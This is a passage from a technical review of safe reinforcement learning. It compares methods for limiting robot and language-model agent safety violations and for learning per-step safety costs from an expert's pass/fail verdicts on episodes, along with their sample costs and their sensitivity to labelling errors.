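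Mestres and colleagues therefore trained policies in simulation and then ran them without further training on two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. To walk safely, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, stay nearly upright and keep its balance point within the area under its feet. Squatting and crawling had their own height limits. The drone had to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

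The researchers compared their method with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, over five training runs per task. On walking, squatting and crawling, their method had far fewer episodes with a violation than PPO without a safety penalty. On squatting, it was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and performed about as well. PPO with a fixed penalty did equally well on squatting when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied greatly between tasks.

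In the simulated drone task, PPO earned more reward but was less safe, even with penalties for collisions. The real drone avoided the obstacles, which is good evidence that the policy works outside the simulator. However, it would take about 300 flights without a collision to support a failure rate below 1%.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments depart from their theory. The experiments used fewer episodes per update than the theorem requires and did not satisfy its condition on step size. The estimates were also biased by unknown amounts, and the training signal was a discounted cost. The results support the algorithm, but the theorem's guarantees do not cover these policies.

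*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes Recovery RL, another way to reduce violations during training. Recovery RL trains one policy to pursue the task and a second to restore safety, and switches to the second when the predicted risk is high. It estimates risk from previously collected data, so the estimate depends on how well those data cover dangerous situations.

### Certifying many policies from the same samples

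Testing policies one at a time is wasteful when there are many candidates. Lu and Yi instead estimate the environment once and use the estimate to judge every policy.

Their algorithm needs a simulator that it can start from any state and action. It works as follows:

1. For each state and action, it draws a fixed number of next states and records how often each occurs.
2. Around these frequencies, it builds a set of transition probabilities that very likely includes the true ones.
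3. For any policy, it works backwards from the last step and computes the failure probability under the worst probabilities in the set. Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate.
4. Among the policies whose certificate is safely below δ, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

Because the sets cover all the transitions at once, the same samples are valid for every policy, including one that the algorithm chooses after seeing them. The calculation keeps track of how much of an allowed total cost remains. For a failing verdict, this record is just the safe-so-far flag. (Their rounding assumes a positive allowance, so a designer who permits no violations would have to use the flag directly.)

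The number of samples needed, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$|S|\,|A|\,\Big(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\rho^2}\Big),$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin below δ. With 10 states, 3 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the reward term comes to 120 million and the safety term to 30 million. Certifying safety is then the cheaper part. Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm of this kind can do much better in the worst case.

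These results depend on strong assumptions. Each action can lead to only a limited number of next states, and the comparison is with the best policy that has the margin ρ. Lu and Yi also assume a planner that can solve the constrained problem in step 4, and solving it may take an impractical amount of computing. The method is promising for small systems such as their battery controller, but it cannot handle a robot that relies on camera images of the street.

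The method proposed for larger problems is a policy-gradient method that needs no model of the environment. It finds a policy that small changes cannot improve much, but that policy may still be far from the best one. It also has to start from a policy that already meets a slightly stricter constraint, so it does not address the stage when almost every episode fails.

The method then tests the policy on fresh episodes and returns "unresolved" if it does not pass. For one constraint, 95% confidence and ρ = 0.01, this test takes 73,778 episodes, compared with 299 for a failure-free test of a 1% limit. The longer test tolerates failures and works for any δ, but it is much less efficient when failures are rare.

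### Training language-model agents

Language-model agents can also learn from sampled runs. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation before a risky action. The reward multiplies several checks that are each 0 or 1, so a single failed check makes it zero. This is close to failing an episode for a single safety violation, but some checks cover only the format of the output, so an agent can fail without doing anything unsafe.

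*RLVP* (2026) rewards the outcome and separately penalizes violations that software can verify. For example, phoning a customer outside business hours breaks a rule but doesn't affect whether the agent settles a billing dispute. With the penalty, nearly 100% of episodes had no violations, and task success stayed high. On a harder benchmark that a small model rarely solved with or without the penalty, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth.

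*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge to compare whole runs of the same task. The judge can prefer an agent that refuses a harmful request at once over one that starts and then stops, even if both runs would pass a simple safety check.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single verdict with a rubric. It scores a run on four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what it entered into them, whether its reply was safe, and how helpful the reply was. Each dimension has its own yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is a weighted average of the four scores.

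The rubric helps when few runs are safe. Loye and colleagues sample eight runs of each task and reward each run relative to the group's average. With a pass/fail reward, a group gives no learning signal if every run fails, which happens in 43% of groups when 10% of runs pass. The rubric usually gives failed runs different scores, so the agent can still learn from them.

The rubric was compared with two simpler rewards: "Rule", which is adapted from Sha and colleagues, and "GuardModel", which is a single safe-or-unsafe judgement by another model. Risk is the average score on four safety benchmarks, where lower is better, and accuracy measures how well the agent calls software tools.

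| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk (%) | Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-14B: risk (%) | Accuracy (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash: risk (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| Rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| GuardModel | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 | 28.2 | 71.0 |

The rubric clearly lowered risk on Qwen3-8B, but on Qwen3-14B its lead over Rule was only 1.6 points. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards produced agents that could no longer use tools, so their low risk scores mean little.

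The comparison does not isolate the effect of using four scores instead of one. The rubric's criteria, which GPT-5.1 wrote for each task, also contain information that the simpler rewards lack, such as which tools the task requires. A fairer baseline would use the same criteria but give no reward to a run that failed any safety criterion.

An average also lets good behaviour make up for a violation. Suppose four dimensions have equal weights and scores from −1 to 1. An agent that enters a customer's password into the wrong tool but is otherwise perfect could get −1 on one dimension and 1 on the other three, an average of 0.5. A harmless run that met three quarters of the criteria on every dimension would also average 0.5. Loye and colleagues can mark a criterion as non-negotiable, but failing it lowers only the score for its own dimension.

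According to *Physical AI*, SafeVLA applies an expected-cost constraint to models that control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements.

No study seems to have directly compared a rubric with a chance constraint. Loye and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the rewards in the other language-model studies have no δ and no λ that adjusts to meet it. A direct test would train the same model on the same safety criteria, once with the rubric's average and once with a limit on the share of runs that fail at least one criterion. It would then compare how often the two agents have a violation when they complete the same number of tasks.

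## Working out which step was unsafe from a failed episode

Most training methods need to know which steps were violations. Sometimes the designer has only an expert who watches a whole delivery and then says "pass" or "fail". SPG-REINFORCE could learn directly from these verdicts, since it uses only whether each episode was safe. But the expert would have to judge every training episode, and simulated robot tasks can take 10,000 or more. The designer can instead collect fewer verdicts and use them to learn a safety cost for each step, which an algorithm can then compute on new episodes without the expert.

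### What a pass and a fail prove

If the expert makes no mistakes, and each action in each state is either always a violation or never one, then a pass means every step in the episode was safe. A fail means only that at least one step was unsafe. In a three-step episode, a pass leaves one possible pattern of safe and unsafe steps, while a fail leaves seven.

Passed episodes make failed ones more informative. Suppose the robot fails a delivery on which it crossed a square, a bridge and a car park. If it has passed other deliveries after doing exactly the same things in the square and on the bridge, the violation must have happened in the car park. If the passed deliveries match only what it did in the square, the violation could have happened on the bridge, in the car park or in both.

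A learning algorithm can do the same with probabilities. Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. The estimated probability that an episode passes is the product of $p(s,a)$ over its steps, and the algorithm adjusts these estimates to fit the expert's verdicts.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, explain why this is hard for long episodes. If an untrained model gives every step a 0.5 probability of being safe, the predicted probability that all 1,000 steps are safe is about $10^{-301}$. The model already predicts failure for every episode, so it learns almost nothing from the failed ones. When they tried this approach, the gradients quickly vanished or became enormous.

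### Giving every step the episode's verdict

Their own method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), avoids the product by treating each step separately:

1. Every step of a passed episode gets the label "safe", and every step of a failed episode gets the label "unsafe".
2. A neural network learns to predict the label from the state and action alone.
3. A step costs 1 if its predicted probability of being safe is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.
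4. A standard constrained learning algorithm improves the policy with these costs. The new policy produces new episodes, the expert judges some of them, and the cycle repeats.

The "safe" labels are all correct, but many of the "unsafe" labels are wrong, because most steps in a failed episode may be harmless. The method relies on harmless steps also turning up in passed episodes. If a state and action occur $g$ times in passed episodes and $b$ times in failed ones, the best possible prediction is

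$$p(s,a) = \frac{g}{g+b}.$$

Suppose a harmless stretch of pavement appears once in each of 100 episodes, half of which fail, and a dangerous junction appears only in the failed ones.

| | Passed episodes | Failed episodes | Predicted probability of being safe | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless pavement | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same pavement after one more failed episode | 50 | 51 | 0.495 | 1 |
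| Dangerous junction | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

RLSF correctly identifies the junction as unsafe, but it only narrowly classifies the pavement as safe. Logically, a single pass would have been enough to show that the pavement is safe. Fitting the product would also classify both correctly, because a safe pavement and an unsafe junction explain all 100 verdicts. RLSF uses less of the information in the passes so that training stays stable on long episodes.

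### How harmless steps get the blame

RLSF assigns a cost to any harmless step that occurs more often in failed episodes than in passed ones. The robot's starting position is in every episode, so if 60% of episodes fail, RLSF assigns a cost of 1 even to standing at the start. Chirra and colleagues met an extreme form of this problem in a driving simulator. Their untrained agent drove so unsafely that the evaluator would have failed every longer stretch, so they used a label for each step instead.

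A harmless corridor that always leads to a hazard appears only in failed episodes, so it gets the same cost as the hazard. Strict deduction can't tell them apart either, because the verdicts would be the same whether the corridor, the hazard or both were unsafe. Only an episode in which the robot enters the corridor, turns back and doesn't fail could show that the corridor is safe. If the corridor has a side door that a better policy would use, the robot loses a safe route by avoiding the corridor.

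A rare state appears in too few judged episodes to average out bad luck. Suppose 20% of the episodes that pass through a harmless alley fail for other reasons. If the expert has judged only one such episode, the alley has a 20% chance of being assigned a cost. With five judged episodes, the chance falls to about 6%. If no judged episode contains a state, its cost depends on how the neural network generalises from other states.

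These errors can also last, because once the alley has a cost, the robot avoids it, and no new episodes can show that it is safe. By contrast, the robot keeps using a dangerous alley that has no cost, which gives the expert a chance to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is one reason their agents became overcautious when the algorithm kept only about the last two rounds of feedback.

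Chirra and colleagues prove that if every state and action appears in the feedback, the learned cost is never lower than the true cost. A policy that meets the limit on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost, though it may earn less reward than it could. Splitting each episode into shorter segments and labeling each one reduces the overestimation, but only labeling every step separately is guaranteed to remove it.

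### Choosing episodes for the expert

The expert's time is limited, so RLSF selects only episodes that contain something new for the expert to judge. It converts each state into a short code so that similar states tend to share a code, then counts how often each code has appeared in judged episodes. A state is novel if its code's count is zero, and the expert sees every episode with at least a set number of novel states. Requests become rarer as the robot encounters fewer new situations.

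In one test, this rule selected about 1,950 episodes on average and led to better policies than selecting 2,000 episodes either at random or by the model's uncertainty. The comparison used only three training runs per method.

The rule has a weakness when the expert judges whole episodes. A state stops being novel after the expert has seen it once, even if that episode failed. A harmless state in a failed episode may need to appear in several passing episodes before it loses its cost, but the rule no longer favors episodes that contain it. The expert sees the state again only if it appears in an episode with enough novel states.

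### Results against a known cost

Chirra and colleagues used whole-episode verdicts in seven simulated tasks, where the agent had to stay within a permitted area or below a speed limit. A script that knew the true cost took the place of the expert, so the verdicts had no mistakes. The script judged between about 650 and 4,170 episodes per task. The table compares six of the tasks with an agent that knew the true cost:

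| Task | Episodes judged | Return, known cost | Return, learned cost | Unsafe steps, known cost (%) | Unsafe steps, learned cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 22.6 | 16.1 | 3.91 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 2,787 | 2,113 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,705 | 1,409 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
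| Walker2d | 4,170 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

With the learned cost, the agents earned 65% to 94% as much reward as with the known cost, and took fewer unsafe steps on four of the six tasks. This is consistent with the learned cost being overly cautious. The comparison also puts the learned cost at a disadvantage, because its figures are averages over six training runs, while those for the known cost come from the best run.

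The share of unsafe steps does not show how many episodes failed. On Walker2d, a 0.05% share over 1,000-step episodes is an average of half a violation per episode. That could mean one violation in every second episode, or one episode in 2,000 that was unsafe at every step.

A script can manage this amount of feedback, but it is a lot for a person. Watching 647 twenty-minute deliveries would take 216 hours. The tasks with small obstacles needed far more feedback, because contacts were too brief to identify from whole-episode verdicts. For those tasks, Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step, which required nearly 7.9 million labels on one navigation task.

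### Violations that depend on a sequence of steps

RLSF gives each state and action a fixed cost, so it cannot learn a rule that depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot may spend at most three of the last 20 steps (15%) outside a marked zone. A third step outside during that period is acceptable and a fourth is a violation, even if the robot is in the same place both times.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, learn rules of this kind with a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from each step to the next. At each step, the network outputs a probability of safety given the state, the action and the summary. The product of these probabilities is the predicted chance that the episode is safe. Low and Kumar fit this product directly to the verdicts, which Chirra and colleagues had found unstable,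 but they use much more data, with about 400,000 episodes per task and labels for shorter stretches within them.

The policy also receives the summary, so it can act more carefully when the robot has almost used up its allowance. Low and Kumar report that their policies reached the target of 90% safe episodes, as judged by the true rule. A version whose policy could not use the summary did worse on three tasks.

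The trained network classified 97–99% of episodes correctly. That may be good enough for a 10% failure limit, but with a 1% limit (δ = 0.01), its errors would be at least as common as the failures it has to detect.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) needs far fewer verdicts. Its network also processes the episode in order, but each step's output is the factor by which that step lowers the predicted chance of a pass. A factor near 1 means the step adds little evidence of a violation. The expert judges the episodes whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 judged episodes per task, the average cost stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks under this selection, but exceeded it on two under random selection.

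In the main experiments, a script marked an episode as failed once its total cost exceeded 25, so an episode with 25 violations still passed. The script gave a verdict every 5 or 20 steps, which helps locate the violation. With only one verdict at the end of each of 5,000 episodes, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks. On HalfCheetah it was 50.8, about twice the limit.

Low and colleagues also compared their method with RLSF on eight tasks. Their method earned more reward on six. It kept the average cost within the limit on all eight, while RLSF did so on seven, even though only RLSF was given the limit. RLSF's average cost was below 6 on five of the tasks, well under the limit of 25, which again suggests that it assigns too much blame.

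### Labels on single actions

An expert who judges only completed episodes cannot identify a hazard that the robot has never encountered, so the robot has to fail before it can learn. If the expert labels single actions instead, the robot can learn about a hazard without failing. For example, it can wait safely at a junction and ask afterwards whether dashing would have been a violation.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses such labels to guarantee that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even during training. Its algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. The agent takes only actions that all remaining candidates permit.

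Suppose every candidate is a speed limit for the junction, and the expert has labelled 1 m/s safe and 3 m/s unsafe. The speeds in between are uncertain, so the robot crosses at 1 m/s. If the expert later labels 2 m/s safe, the robot may cross at up to 2 m/s. SABRE rewards the robot for reaching states where some actions are still safe under one candidate and unsafe under another, and the expert labels only those actions.

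With high probability, the final policy is also close to the best safe one. Halving the acceptable loss of reward at least doubles the bound on the number of episodes, but raises the bound on the number of labels only by a fixed amount. In a small simulation with five-step episodes, SABRE found a near-optimal policy without taking any unsafe actions, using labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

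The guarantee requires correct labels, a policy already known to be safe (such as standing still), and a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. The last condition is the hardest to check. For a robot that relies on camera images of a street, nobody can list candidate rules and be sure that one is exactly right.

### What one mistaken pass does

A mistaken pass does the most damage to a method that follows strict logic. If the expert overlooks a collision, the method marks every step of the delivery as safe, including the collision, and no later fail can reverse that. If the expert misses 5% of violations and a dangerous junction appears in 20 judged deliveries, the chance of at least one mistaken pass is 64%. SABRE is similarly fragile, because one wrong label can eliminate the true safety rule from its candidates.

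RLSF copes much better with an occasional mistake. With 19 fails and one mistaken pass, the junction has a 5% predicted probability of being safe and still gets a cost. The expert would have to pass at least half of the deliveries that include the junction before RLSF stopped assigning it a cost. Discarding information that would be useful if verdicts were perfect therefore gives RLSF some protection when they are not.

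That protection is weak for rare hazards. If the expert mistakenly passes the only judged delivery through a dangerous alley, the alley gets a learned cost of zero. The policy may then start using the alley regularly, but the selection rule does not prioritize showing it to the expert again because it is no longer novel. Mistaken passes also invalidate Chirra and colleagues' proof that the learned cost is never too low, because the proof assumes that no unsafe step ever appears in a passed episode.

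Repeated mistakes of the same kind are worse because averaging does not correct them. If a camera never shows the robot's left side, the expert passes every delivery whose only collision is on the left, and training then favours routes whose collisions the expert cannot see. A designer can guard against both problems by having a second person review a random sample of passed episodes, including familiar ones.

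Low and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by reversing a share of the verdicts in both directions. On Hopper, the average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with 5% of verdicts wrong and to 49.0 with 20%, against a limit of 25. The other three tasks stayed within the limit at error rates of up to 10%. At 20%, two of them slightly exceeded it, and the reward on AntRun fell by more than a third. Low and colleagues call their method robust to moderate noise, but on Hopper an error rate of 5% was enough to push the average cost over the limit.

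They also ran a small test with a human judge, who failed an episode if the simulated robot fell within 150 steps. After 100 verdicts per training run, the robot stayed upright in 66.7% of test episodes, compared with 50.0% when trained with RLSF. Because the test had only one judge and three training runs, it is only weak evidence that one method handles human verdicts better.

### Placing the learned cost in a constraint

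A learned cost determines which steps the algorithm counts as unsafe, but the designer still has to decide whether to limit the average count or the share of failed episodes.

| Method | What the expert judges | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues | Whole episodes, or every step in harder tasks | Expected cost |
| Low and Kumar | Episodes and stretches within them | Share of safe episodes, through a stricter limit on a sum |
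| Low and colleagues | Episodes, usually with intermediate verdicts | Share of acceptable episodes, through a stricter limit on a sum |
| Bennett and colleagues | Single actions | No unsafe action |

In the seven tasks with whole-episode verdicts, Chirra and colleagues set the expected-cost limit to zero, where the two constraints are the same.

The two methods that target the share of safe episodes limit a sum of logarithms instead of the product of step probabilities. To keep that sum finite, Low and colleagues cap the cost of a single step at 7. For a target of 90% acceptable episodes, their average cost per episode must be at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the network's predictions were all certain and it marked one step as unsafe in each bad episode, at most 0.105/7, or 1.5%, of episodes could be bad. If it marked two steps, the limit would be 0.75%. The constraint is therefore much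 stricter than the 10% the designer allows, and it depends on the number of steps marked unsafe, as an expected-cost constraint does.

The reported results are average total costs, which do not show whether the policies met the 90% target. On BallRun, the average was 24.7, which is possible even if most episodes went above 25 and failed.

Blaming too many steps also affects the two constraints differently. Suppose 1% of deliveries go down a harmless 20-step corridor and hit someone at the end, and the learned cost marks all 20 corridor steps as violations along with the collision. The learned average is then 0.21 violations per delivery, when the true average is 0.01. An algorithm that combined the learned cost with the safe-so-far flag would still compute a failure rate of 1%, because those deliveries fail anyway. None of the four methods combines the two, although doing so would suit feedback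 that labels whole episodes as safe or unsafe.

The flag does not help with false alarms scattered over safe deliveries. If the learned cost independently marked 0.1% of safe steps as unsafe, about 70% of safe 1,200-step deliveries would appear to have failed. The designer should therefore have the expert judge 299 new deliveries by the finished policy, without using the learned cost. If the expert passes them all, the test supports a failure rate below 1%, or below about 1.05% if the expert misses one failed delivery in 20.
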